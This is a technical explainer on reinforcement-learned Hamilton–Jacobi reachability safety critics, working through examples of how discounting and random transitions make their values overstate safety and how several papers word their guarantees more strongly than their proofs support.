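# Misreported safety claims for reinforcement-learned reachability critics

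## What a learned safety critic computes and what its value can mean

A safety critic is a neural network that takes the current state of a controlled system and predicts how safe the system's future will be. The system may be a drone, a car, a walking robot or a program that acts on a computer. Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its predictions and choice of actions by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The network outputs one number for each state. Engineers often use that number in a safety filter, a runtime rule that replaces a proposed action when the number falls too low.

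The method descends from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that computes the safe set, meaning the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The classical method lays a grid over all possible states and solves an equation at every grid point, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), a survey of the field, puts the practical limit at six variables. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed that reinforcement learning could go further. It compared learned results with analytic and numerical solutions on problems small enough to have such solutions, then trained critics for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Its stated aim was to "approximate the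 safe set".

Many later critics use the equation from that paper. A positive output could mean three different things: that no disturbance can make the system fail, that failure is improbable, or that the system keeps its distance from failure on average. If the system's motion is partly random, a positive output establishes none of these, even when training has solved the equation exactly.

### The safety margin and its lowest point

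A state, written s, describes the system at one instant, including its position, speed, battery charge and anything else that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A disturbance is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or another driver's actions. It may be random or adversarial.

In the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) distinguishes two kinds of bad state. The failure set contains the states that are unacceptable in themselves. The unsafe set contains the states from which the system can no longer avoid entering the failure set. A car one metre from a wall and heading for it at motorway speed is in the unsafe set but not yet in the failure set.

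The safety margin g(s) measures how far a state is from failure. It is negative when the state counts as a failure and grows as the state moves away from failure. For a drone it might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, less the radius of the drone. The margin describes the present instant only, so the car in front of the wall still has a positive margin. To find out whether the car is safe, one has to look along the whole future trajectory for the lowest margin on it. The undiscounted safety value is the best result that any policy can achieve by this measure:

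V(s) = max over policies of { min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) }, starting from s₀ = s.

After a single bad instant, no later recovery can raise the minimum. This distinguishes the value from an ordinary reinforcement-learning score, which adds up rewards so that good moments can offset bad ones. V(s) is at least zero exactly when some policy keeps the system out of the failure set forever.

This definition leaves out disturbances. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a precursor of the 2019 paper, models them as an opponent's moves. The controller chooses actions that maximize the lowest margin, and the disturbance takes the values in a bounded set that minimize it. The disturbance at each moment may depend on the controller's actions up to that moment, but not on later ones. A positive value in this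 game is a worst-case statement that covers every disturbance in the set.

The undiscounted value also satisfies a relation between neighbouring states, which makes it possible to compute the value without enumerating whole trajectories. Writing s′ for the state that follows s under action a,

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin from the next state on. A relation of this type is called a Bellman equation.

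Positive means safe in these formulas, but some papers use the opposite sign. Ganai and colleagues use positive values for failure, as do Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *λ-Reachability*, a training method for humanoid robots. Minima then become maxima, and the controller tries to lower the value. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses both conventions. A positive margin means failure in its own equations but a safe state in the update rule it restates from Fisac and colleagues.

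### Why the equation has a discount factor

Reinforcement learning solves a Bellman equation by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. With the undiscounted safety equation, this procedure can settle on a wrong solution. Suppose a system's margins never fall below −5 and the first guess is −10 in every state. The update computes min{g(s), −10}, which is −10 everywhere, so the guess never changes and satisfies the equation even though it is not the true value. Akametalu and colleagues use this argument to show that the undiscounted update has many solutions and converges to the correct one only from a suitable start. Grid methods can supply that start by setting the first guess equal to the margin. A neural network begins with arbitrary weights, and each update changes its output in many states at once, so a method that tolerates any start suits it better.

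Fisac and colleagues therefore changed the equation. Their version, the discounted safety Bellman equation, is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges the difference between two guesses, and the factor γ shrinks it. After each update, any two guesses are closer together than before by at least that factor. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction mapping, and it has exactly one solution, which repeated updates reach from any start. The stuck guess of −10 now moves: with γ = 0.9, one update turns it into 0.1·g(s) − 9.

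Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends at once and only the present margin counts; otherwise future margins count too. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with restoring the contraction but describes the discounting as inserted "ad hoc".

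The complaint has some substance, because discounting can change the sign of the answer. Take a system with no randomness and no choice of action. The margin is 1 now and −0.1 from the next step on, forever. Failure is certain, and the undiscounted value is −0.1. In the discounted equation the value of the failed state is also −0.1, but with γ = 0.9 the value of the present state is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.1 − 0.09 = +0.01.

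A critic that solved the equation perfectly would place this state on the safe side of zero, one step before a certain failure.

Failures deeper than a margin of −0.1 cause the same problem if they lie further off. If the margin is 1 for k steps and then −1 forever, the equation gives a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. This is positive when the failure is at least 7 steps away for γ = 0.9, 69 steps for γ = 0.99, and 693 steps for γ = 0.999. A controller that acts fifty times a second covers 69 steps in under a second and a half.

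Discounting never lowers the exact value, because the minimum in the equation cannot exceed g(s) and mixing in more of g(s) can only raise the result. The set of states marked as safe therefore includes every state that the undiscounted value marks as safe, but it may also include unsafe ones. Hsu and colleagues point out this missing guarantee when they contrast the equation with their own discounted equation for systems that must also reach a goal, which errs on the cautious side. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, since the discounted value approaches the undiscounted one in that limit. Chen and colleagues note that the gap between γ and 1 also keeps training stable, so raising γ improves accuracy but reduces stability. In the standard method they trained as a baseline for their humanoid experiments, γ rose from 0.9 and stopped at 0.99.

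### Three readings of a safety number

So far each action has led to one definite next state. In most applications it does not. The wind varies, sensors are noisy, and the simulator may draw friction or payload at random. The training procedure itself stays the same. It observes one transition from s to some next state s′ and forms a target,

(1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), V(s′) },

then moves the network's output at s a little towards it. (V(s′) already includes the best choice of action, or the action of a fixed policy, depending on what the critic evaluates.) The next visit to s may lead to a different s′ and so to a different target. The output settles at the average of the targets, which means that the trained value satisfies

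V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), V(s′) } ],

with E standing for the average over next states. The opponent of the 2018 formulation has disappeared. Unless the engineers add an adversary to the simulator, no step of the training looks for the worst next state, and unlikely disasters enter with the small weight that their probability gives them.

What could one hope that V(s) means now? Let M be the lowest margin on a trajectory from s, that is, the minimum of g(sₜ) over all t ≥ 0. M differs from run to run. There are three natural ways to turn it into a single number:

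- the worst-case margin, which is the minimum of M over every disturbance sequence in a stated set D;
- the probability of safety, Pr(M ≥ 0), under a stated distribution of disturbances;
- the expected minimum margin, E[M], under such a distribution.

Reading a critic as a worst-case guarantee means claiming that no disturbance in D leads to failure. Fisac's slides give the form of such a guarantee: for every starting state in one named set and every disturbance in another, the system never enters the failure set. Reading a critic as a probability means claiming that failure occurs with at most a stated probability, usually over a finite horizon, in which case the minimum is taken only up to that horizon. Some recent critics are designed to give a probability. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), for example, states that its critic's discounted value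 "retains a clear probabilistic interpretation". Reading a critic as an expected margin means claiming only that the average of M has a certain value.

The claims differ in strength. If the worst-case margin is non-negative and D covers everything that can happen, then the probability of safety is 1 and the expected minimum margin is also non-negative. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, the expected minimum margin can be zero even when half of all runs fail, or when nearly all of them fail if the successful runs stay far enough from danger.

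There is still one way to get from an expected margin to a probability. M can never exceed the margin at the start, g(s), and it is negative in every run that fails. So E[M] is at most g(s) times the probability of safety, and for a positive g(s)

Pr(M ≥ 0) ≥ E[M] / g(s).

If the current margin is 1 and the expected minimum margin, E[M], is 0.9, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 0.9. An engineer who knew E[M] could therefore bound the probability of failure, but a margin critic does not compute E[M].

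### An example with two states

Suppose a drone flies down a narrow corridor into an open yard. Call the corridor state A, with a margin of 1 metre, and the yard state B, with a margin of 3 metres. A always leads to B. From B, the wind leaves the drone either hovering in the open forever with a margin of 3 metres or stuck in a wall forever with a margin of −1 metre, each with probability one half. The controller cannot affect any of these transitions.

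The values of the two final states are 3 and −1. At B, with γ = 0.9, the average target is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × ½(3 − 1) = 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2.

At A, the next state is always B, so the target is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1.2} = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

Listing the two possible runs from A gives the true quantities. The lucky run has margins 1, 3, 3 and so on, so its minimum is 1. The unlucky run has a minimum of −1.

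| Quantity | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critic, γ = 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Expected minimum margin | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of safety | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case margin | −1 | −1 |

The critic's value at A is 1.0, the same as the margin at A. Taken at face value, this value would mean the drone never gets closer to a wall than it is now, but the drone hits a wall half the time. Substituting 1.0 for E[M] in the inequality above would give a safety probability of 1.

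The value at A is 1 for any γ, so discounting does not explain it. The value at B is 3 − 2γ, which is always above 1, so the minimum at A is always 1. Raising γ towards 1 lowers the value at B towards its expected minimum margin of 1 but leaves the value at A unchanged. Better training would not change the value at A either, because 1.0 is the exact solution of the equation.

### Averages and minima in the wrong order

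The error at A arises because the equation averages the runs from B before capping their scores. The drone keeps a margin of 3 in the lucky run and scores −1 in the crash, so the average at B is 1. But a run that began in the corridor can score at most 1, because the corridor is part of the run. By the time the equation applies this cap at A, the 3 has already offset the crash. Capping each run first would give 1 and −1, which average to 0, the correct expected minimum margin.

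Jensen's inequality is the general statement behind this. For a fixed number c, the function min{c, x} is concave in x: it rises with x and then goes flat. For a concave function, the value at an average is at least the average of the values, so that

min{ c, E[X] } ≥ E[ min{ c, X } ].

At A, c is 1 and X is 3 or −1 with equal chance. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

The argument extends to every state of every such system. Write m(s) for the true expected minimum margin from s under a fixed policy. The lowest margin from s is the smaller of g(s) and the lowest margin from s′ onwards. Applying Jensen's inequality to what happens after s′ gives

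m(s) ≤ E[ min{ g(s), m(s′) } ].

The right side of this is at most g(s), so the discount term, which mixes in some g(s), cannot lower it. Inserting m into the right side of the trained equation therefore gives a result at least as large as m. A second update gives a result at least as large as the first, and so on. Since the updates converge to the trained value V, V(s) ≥ m(s) in every state and for every discount factor. If the critic picks the best action at each step, V is at least as large as it would be for any one policy, so the inequality still holds.

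Discounting and averaging thus both bias the exact critic towards classifying states as safe. (A network that only approximates the solution can err in either direction.) Negative exact values are therefore more informative than positive ones. If the exact value is negative, the expected minimum margin is negative under every policy, so every policy fails with positive probability. A positive value does not guarantee that some policy always avoids failure.

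Interpreting γ as the probability of continuing has the same defect. Suppose a deterministic system has margins of 1, then 3, then −1 forever. With γ = 0.9, the discounted equation gives the first state a value of −0.44. Actually ending the episode with probability 0.1 at each step and averaging the lowest margin seen by then would give −0.62. We can use the interpretation to explain where the equation's terms come from, but not what its solution measures.

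An engineer can train a critic whose output converges to the expected minimum margin by running each trajectory to the end, taking the lowest margin on it as the target, and letting the network average those targets. At A the targets would be 1 and −1, and the output would settle at 0. Chen and colleagues explain that few people use such targets alone because they vary greatly from run to run and require complete trajectories. Their own method samples how many steps to look ahead before using the network's estimate, so it lies between the one-step target and the full trajectory. They derive it for deterministic systems. Under random transitions, the length of the look-ahead would also affect which number the critic learns, since a longer one leaves fewer points at which the critic averages before taking the minimum.

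Published descriptions do not always distinguish these quantities. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues describe the result of applying the undiscounted recursion to a random system as the "expected maximum cost along a trajectory", which, with their reversed sign, is the expected-margin reading. This description does not hold for signed margins. At A, the expected maximum cost is 0, but the recursion gives −1. The survey, however, defines cost as zero in every state without a violation. Taking the maximum of zero and a non-negative number changes nothing, so averaging introduces no error until the first violation, and the description is exact if that violation ends the episode. Ganai and colleagues also say that such a value is not useful for hard constraints, since a random system will usually have some chance of a violation from most states. For random systems they instead use a signal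 that is only ever 0 or 1, for which the average and the maximum can be taken in either order.

Another version of the stochastic equation puts the expectation inside the minimum. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines random transitions with an adversarial disturbance and writes the inner term as min{g(s), E[V(s′)]}. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least as large as the average of sampled minima, and the gap can be wide. If the yard had a margin of 1 instead of 3, sampled one-step targets at B would average 0.1, while this equation would give 1.0. The paper's convergence proof assumes that training targets are unbiased estimates of the equation's right-hand side. When transitions are random, a target that uses a single sampled next state does not in general satisfy this assumption.

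Rao and colleagues call the states with a value of at least zero the safe set of the policy "under γ → 1". This is correct if the current state, action and disturbance fully determine the next state. With random transitions it can fail, because their equation also gives A a value of 1 for every γ. They state their safety theorem more carefully, with the separate assumption that the critic is negative for any action that could carry the system out of the region where safety is possible. An action that led from a safe state into A would violate that assumption. They also state that the strict guarantee no longer holds once a neural network approximates the value. In their tests, with 1,500 simulated runs in each of 11 environments, they report "near-zero" violations rather than zero.

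### When the readings agree

Most of these distinctions disappear for deterministic systems. If each action leads to one next state and there is no disturbance, a policy produces a single trajectory from each state. The lowest margin on that trajectory is both the worst case and the average, and the probability of safety is either 0 or 1. An exact solution with γ tending to 1 then supports all three readings. The survey classifies the method in the 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues as deterministic, and the paper's claim to approximate the safe set is sound in that setting. The same claim is unsupported for a critic that learned from random transitions.

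The requirement that γ tend to 1 has attracted work of its own. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, propose a discounted equation whose solution has the correct sign for any amount of discounting. They take over a value function from earlier work by Choi and colleagues, in which the margin at each future time is multiplied by a factor that decays with time, and only then does one take the minimum. The factor is always positive, so a negative margin stays negative however late it occurs. El-Hajj and colleagues supply the Bellman equation for this function and prove that the update is a contraction. They treat the problem of reaching a target and remark that avoiding a failure set is analogous. In discrete steps, the version for avoidance is

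V(s) = min{ g(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) }.

In the earlier example, with a margin of 1 now and −0.1 at every later step, this gives 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, whereas Fisac and colleagues' equation gave +0.01. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a related result for the probability of safely reaching a known safe region, whose discounted value is positive in the same states as its undiscounted value.

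The value has the correct sign but, at least over an infinite horizon, it no longer works as a margin for safe states. If a system stays safe forever, its margins are multiplied by ever smaller factors, and the minimum tends to zero. Every safe state then has a value of exactly 0, however close it is to failure. Unsafe states can have values very close to 0. With γ = 0.9, a failure of margin −0.1 fifty steps ahead gives a value of about −0.0005, which a neural network would have to distinguish from 0. El-Hajj and colleagues report that their numerical solutions place the boundary where Hamilton–Jacobi solutions do, but a learned critic needs more precision near that boundary than most networks can reliably provide.

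Their proofs cover deterministic dynamics without disturbances. An engineer can still use the same update with random transitions, and in the drone example it gives −0.45 at B and −0.405 at A. Both signs are right because a safe outcome now contributes zero to the average and cannot cancel a crash. However, −0.405 is still neither a margin in metres nor a probability of failure.

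## Reach-avoid reinforcement learning and the source of its guarantee

Most controlled systems have a task to finish as well as failures to avoid. In a reach-avoid problem, the controller must bring the system into a target set without entering the failure set on the way. The reach-avoid set contains every state from which some policy can do this. Hsu and colleagues derived their discounted equation for this problem, and the title of their 2021 paper includes the phrase "safety and liveness guarantees". In computer science, liveness means that a system eventually does what it should, which here is to reach the target.

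"Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning" proves that the exact solution of its discounted Bellman equation never marks a state as safe to reach the goal from when it is not. It also proves that learning with a table of values converges to that solution. Neither proof covers neural networks. For those, the guarantee comes from a simulator that checks the learned policy while the system runs.

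### An equation that errs on the cautious side

Besides the safety margin g(s), the problem needs a target margin ℓ(s), which is zero or positive inside the target and negative outside it. (Hsu and colleagues use the opposite sign for both. The formulas here keep positive numbers for good outcomes.) The score of a trajectory is

max over t ≥ 0 of min{ ℓ(sₜ), g(s₀), …, g(sₜ) }.

For each possible arrival time t, one takes the smallest of the target margin at t and all the safety margins up to t, then picks the t with the best result. The score is at least zero exactly when the system is in the target at some moment and has not failed by then. The undiscounted value V(s) is the best score that any policy can achieve, and it satisfies

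V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }.

The system can count its present target margin or carry on to the next state, and the current safety margin caps whichever is better. This equation is no more a contraction than the undiscounted safety equation was, so Hsu and colleagues add a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }.

The first term contains min{ℓ(s), g(s)}, the score of a trajectory that stops immediately. This score is never larger than the expression that γ multiplies, because stopping early removes later chances to reach the target. The exact discounted value is therefore at most the undiscounted value, in every state and for every γ. In the safety-only equation, the discounted value is instead at least the undiscounted value, because stopping early removes later chances to fail. Hsu and colleagues claim the guarantee only for their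 own equation.

Suppose a system moves towards its target with no choice of action. Its safety margin is always 1, and its target margin is −1 for k steps and 1 from then on. Success is certain, but the discounted value at the start is 2γᵏ − 1. This is negative when the target is at least 7 steps away for γ = 0.9, or 69 steps for γ = 0.99, the same distances at which the safety-only equation failed to detect a certain failure. The exact critic therefore marks a solvable state as unsolvable, which wastes an opportunity but does not cause a crash. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states marked as solvable grows with γ. It approaches the true reach-avoid set as γ tends to 1, provided that the true set has an interior and the value is not flat along its boundary.

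The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, because the score ignores everything after t. Hsu and colleagues point out that the reach-avoid set can include states from which failure is eventually unavoidable, as long as the system can reach the target first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared reaching the target with staying there on two simulated vehicles, an air taxi and a tractor that has to draw level with a moving harvester. An earlier reach-avoid method brought the air taxi safely into the target in 98.9% of runs and the tractor in 100%. It kept the air taxi there in 0% of runs and the tractor in 73.5%, because it approached the target at full speed and could not slow down in time.

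### From the equation to a trained network

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, can store a separate value for every pair of state and action. Hsu and colleagues prove that this tabular version converges to the exact discounted solution with probability 1, given unlimited exploration and suitably shrinking learning rates. The proof assumes a finite grid of states and actions and a transition function that returns a single next state. It therefore covers a deterministic grid model, and the result is cautious about that model. If the grid misrepresents the continuous system, the caution may not carry over. (The printed learning rule takes a maximum over next actions where the paper's sign convention calls for a minimum. The equation behind it has the minimum, so this looks like a misprint.)

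In a test with a point moving in two dimensions past three obstacles, the sets learned with a table of 81 × 241 cells stayed inside the analytic set. The sets learned by a neural network on the same problem mostly did too, with some errors near the boundary. Hsu and colleagues state explicitly that deep networks lack the table's convergence guarantee.

The equation's conservative bias does little to offset such errors because it shrinks as γ rises. Hsu and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 in some tests. In others they raised it from 0.8 to 0.999999, because starting as high as 0.99 made learning extremely slow. With γ = 0.9999, the exact critic in the example above still classifies a target 6,931 steps away as reachable. So little bias remains that an ordinary network error near the boundary can turn a negative value positive.

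They measured how often this happened. A false success is a state that the network marks as solvable but from which the learned policy fails in simulation, and a false failure is the reverse. The Dubins car in the table below is a simplified car that drives at constant speed, can only steer, and has to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The lunar lander is a common simulated benchmark. In the attack–defence game, one Dubins car tries to reach a target before another catches it.

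| System | State variables | False successes, network alone | False failures, network alone | False successes, simulated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% | 0 by construction |
| Dubins car, low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% | 0 by construction |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% | not reported |
| Attack–defence game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% | 33% against a stronger defender |

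The network-only rates for the game come from 15⁶ starting states (about 11.4 million), each run for 100 time steps. Hsu and colleagues give no sample size for the car or the lander.

To address these errors, *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes the loss function so that the learned value should lie below the true one, citing the approximation error of neural networks. Hsu and colleagues instead stop relying on the network's value.

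### Checking the policy by simulation

The learned value "may not, by itself, constitute a reliable safety-liveness indicator", they write. They therefore treat the network as an untrusted oracle, which means that its policy is only a suggestion and a simulation decides whether to believe it. The resulting safety filter works as follows:

1. Before the start, simulate the learned policy from the initial state. Proceed only if the simulated system reaches the target without failing.
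2. At each time step, let any other controller propose an action, for example one trained for speed. Simulate that action for one step and then the learned policy from the state it leads to.
3. If this simulated run reaches the target without failing, execute the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, execute the action of the learned policy.

The fourth step is safe because an earlier check already covered it. The system is in its present state either because the filter accepted an action after simulating a successful run from that state, or because the system is following a run the filter had already simulated. In both cases, the learned policy has a known way to the target. The same argument applies at each later step until the system reaches the target.

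The guarantee comes from the simulator and does not depend on how well the network has learned. A network with random weights would also produce no false successes under the same check, but it would have very few states from which to start. Training makes the filter useful by enlarging the set of states from which the simulated policy succeeds.

The zeros in the table follow from the same logic and are not measurements, because a simulated success is a real one if the simulator is exact. The check still missed some solvable states, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5% for the two cars. These rates presumably compare the simulated policy with the analytic reach-avoid set, since comparing the simulation with itself would show no errors. They are therefore not directly comparable with the false-failure rates for the network alone.

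Hsu and colleagues say the approach guarantees safety and liveness for high-dimensional systems that classical methods cannot handle. The argument extends to such systems, but the only zeros they report are for a car with three state variables. They estimate that grid methods can handle about five state variables.

Liveness also needs a rule that is missing from the four steps. Suppose the other controller drives in circles in the middle of the reach-avoid set. Every proposed action leaves a successful route to the target, so the filter accepts every one, and the car circles forever without failing or reaching the target. The filter keeps success possible, but the system is certain to reach the target only if the learned policy eventually takes over for good, for instance after a deadline.

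### When the simulation and the world differ

Hsu and colleagues state the main condition in the body of the paper, where they promise success "provided we have an accurate simulator available at runtime". They mention a simulator with a known error bound as an alternative, but the check would then need a margin large enough to cover the error.

A small error in the simulation can defeat the check. Suppose the simulated fallback takes 40 steps to pass an obstacle and clears it by 20 centimetres, but the real vehicle drifts towards the obstacle by one centimetre per step. The vehicle will crash even though the check succeeded. Repeating the simulation from the measured position at every step will reveal the drift, but perhaps too late. By then, the new simulations may fail for both the proposed action and the fallback, leaving the filter with no verified action.

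In Hsu and colleagues' attack–defence game, the cars' movement is simulated exactly, but simulating the attacker's future requires an assumption about how the defender will behave. They first let the defender follow its own learned policy, then searched for better defences. They divided 50 time steps into ten intervals, kept the defender's action fixed within each, and tried all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, with a second round where the first left the game undecided. They drew 500 starting states from those that the original simulation had scored as wins and losses for the attacker. In 33% of the supposed wins, the attacker did not win against the best defence they found. The true share could be higher, because the search covered only defences that hold each action for five steps. The error rate for the supposed losses was 1.2%.

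They present this as a test of how close the learned policies are to optimal play. For a safety filter, it means that simulating one opponent does not protect against others. A guarantee would have to cover every permitted move, as in the worst-case formulation of Akametalu and colleagues. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) also uses a worst-case formulation, with the same form of discounted reach-avoid value and an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance.

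If the dynamics are random, a simulated run is only one sample of what may happen, so a fallback that fails one time in twenty passes a single check 95% of the time. After a pass, the real system may move to a state the simulation never visited, so the argument that each check covers the next step no longer holds.

The cautious equation fails under random transitions as well. Suppose a drone has a safety margin of 3 and a target margin of −1. The wind carries it with equal chance deep into the target, where both margins are 3, or into a wall, where both are −1 forever. With γ = 0.9 the critic learns the average

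0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × ½(3 − 1) = 0.8.

In a deterministic system, this value would guarantee arrival. Here the drone crashes half the time, and raising γ towards 1 raises the value towards 1 without making a crash less likely.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, recover a one-sided guarantee for random systems by changing the margins. In the sign convention used here, they assign a fixed number M to every target state and −M to every failure state, so landing deep inside the target can no longer outweigh a crash. They prove that a positive value, divided by M, is a lower bound on the probability of success. With M = 1, the drone's value under their equation is 0.9 × ½(1 − 1) = 0, which is a true but uninformative bound. A success that is T steps away contributes only γᵀ, so the bound is weak for long tasks, and they introduce a correction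 factor to offset this.

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) obtains the exact reach-avoid probability over a finite horizon. It adds the remaining time to the state, stops the system once it enters the target or the failure set, and replaces the minimum and maximum with a reward that adds up to that probability.

The filter also needs a fallback that it has already verified. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a four-legged robot walking among obstacles, but without a verified fallback. Their filter simulates about 150 physics steps ahead and, if it predicts a collision, searches for better places to put the feet. It treats collisions as large penalties, and no earlier check ensures that the search will find a safe plan. In simulation, where the filter had the exact position of every obstacle,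 the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with the other methods they tried. They claim "substantial reductions in safety violations" rather than a guarantee.

### What happens to the conditions in later papers

The need for an accurate simulator is first omitted in the original paper's own abstract. Hsu and colleagues attribute the "zero-violation guarantees" there to a model-predictive supervisory scheme, which hints at a model, but they do not say that the model must be accurate. In their online summary, they likewise credit the supervisory scheme with "guaranteed safety and liveness" and do not mention the simulator. Readers of either version would learn that the network needs supervision, but not that the supervision needs an accurate simulator.

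Later papers that build on the work mostly preserve the limits on its guarantee. Ganai and colleagues' survey lists it among the methods without noise or disturbance and introduces its equation for deterministic systems. The survey omits both the simulated check and the zero-violation claim that depends on it. Chenevert and colleagues cite the work only as an example of scaling reachability to larger systems. They say their own method finds the exact set "in the absence of training errors", then measure the effect of those errors. In 2,000 simulated runs for each vehicle, with disturbances trained to oppose the controller, the learned set predicted the outcome correctly 95.8% of the time for the air taxi and 99.4% for the tractor.

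*Agile But Safe* (2024), a paper on fast-running legged robots, reuses the discounted equation and its proof but applies them to one fixed policy. In the sign convention used here, a positive value then means that this policy will succeed, whereas in the original it means that some policy can. The change is valid because a fixed policy is a special case, and it suits a robot that will run that policy. As in the original, the proof applies to the exact value, not to the network that approximates it.

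Shirwatkar and colleagues use the loosest wording. Under safe reinforcement learning with formal guarantees, they list a method in which a reach-avoid value network decides when a robot switches from an agile policy to a recovery policy. The description matches *Agile But Safe*. They attach no condition about exact solutions, deterministic dynamics or simulation, and warn only that such methods remain vulnerable outside the situations they trained on. But in tests by Hsu and colleagues, networks produced between 6.6% and 23.3% false successes on the same systems they had trained on. Hsu and colleagues considered it unreliable to use a network's value in this way, as the only basis for the switching decision.

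None of these papers cites Hsu and colleagues directly for an unconditional guarantee, so none is a clear case of false citation. Hsu and colleagues do not misreport their own results either. They publish the false-success rates, state that they need an accurate simulator, and include the search that overturned a third of the attacker's simulated wins. Their title is still easy to misread because it attributes the guarantee to reinforcement learning, when for neural networks the guarantee comes from the simulator.

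## A discounted failure score reported as a probability

A failure-indicator critic is trained on a signal that is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. Unlike with a margin critic, a wide clearance in one run cannot offset a crash in another, and the signal's average over many runs is the share of runs that fail. With a discount factor, however, a failure k steps ahead counts only as γᵏ, so the average falls below the probability of failure.

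In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic of this kind and wrote that it estimates the "true probability" of future failure. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), has two phases. During pre-training, a simulated robot learns an easy task in a setting where failures are acceptable, and the critic learns from those failures. During fine-tuning, the robot learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. The software samples several actions, discards those that score above a threshold ε and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest score.

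### What the score measures

Write I(s) for the failure signal. The critic's equation is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the policy's next action. An episode ends at its first failure. If that failure comes K steps from now, the run contributes γᴷ to the average. A run without a failure contributes 0.

Just after defining this number, Srinivasan and colleagues call it an estimate of the true probability that the policy will fail. In the next paragraph they call it a "cumulative discounted probability of failure" and explain that the discount limits how far back in time the failure signal spreads. The second description is accurate, but the first would be accurate only for γ = 1. At lower values of γ, the gap between the score and the true probability is large. The table gives exact scores for four simple cases. If the chance of failure is p at every step, the score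 is pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| Situation | Score, γ = 0.9 | Score, γ = 0.7 | Probability of failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure in 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Certain failure in 20 steps | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 100% |
| 1% chance of failure at every step | 0.083 | 0.023 | 63% |
| 4.7% chance of failure at every step | 0.30 | 0.099 | 99% |

In the last two rows failure is certain in the long run.

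The exact score is still a probability, but it is the probability that the system fails before an episode of random length ends. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that such an episode continues at each step. That interpretation gives wrong values for margin critics but is exact for this score. The episodes last 9 steps on average when γ is 0.9, and 2.3 steps when γ is 0.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, with γ = 0.65 for one navigation task. Their episodes lasted up to 500 steps for a walking robot, 100 for a robotic hand and 30 for the navigation task. At γ = 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.082 and passes the filter. At γ = 0.65, one that is certain to happen in six steps passes. In the navigation task, a constant 5.9% chance of failure per step also scores just under 0.1, although 84% of 30-step episodes would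 then end in failure.

Because γᴷ is at most 1, the exact score never exceeds the probability of failure. A threshold of 0.1 on the score can therefore admit actions whose probability of failure is far above 10%.

### Risk per step and risk per episode

Even an accurate failure probability means little without the period it covers. For the harder task, Srinivasan and colleagues state the constraint E[I(sₜ)] < ε, where the average is over the states the policy visits. This limits the share of time steps spent in a failure state. An episode ends when it fails, so it contains at most one such step. With ε = 0.1, every episode could end in failure without breaking the constraint if episodes average more than ten steps.

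They nevertheless conclude that the policy should "always stay outside of the unsafe region" with a probability set by ε. The constraint does not support this claim about whole episodes. If the chance of failure is p at every step, the risk over T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. A 10% risk per step becomes 96% over 30 steps. To keep the risk of a 500-step episode below 10%, the risk per step must stay below about 0.02%.

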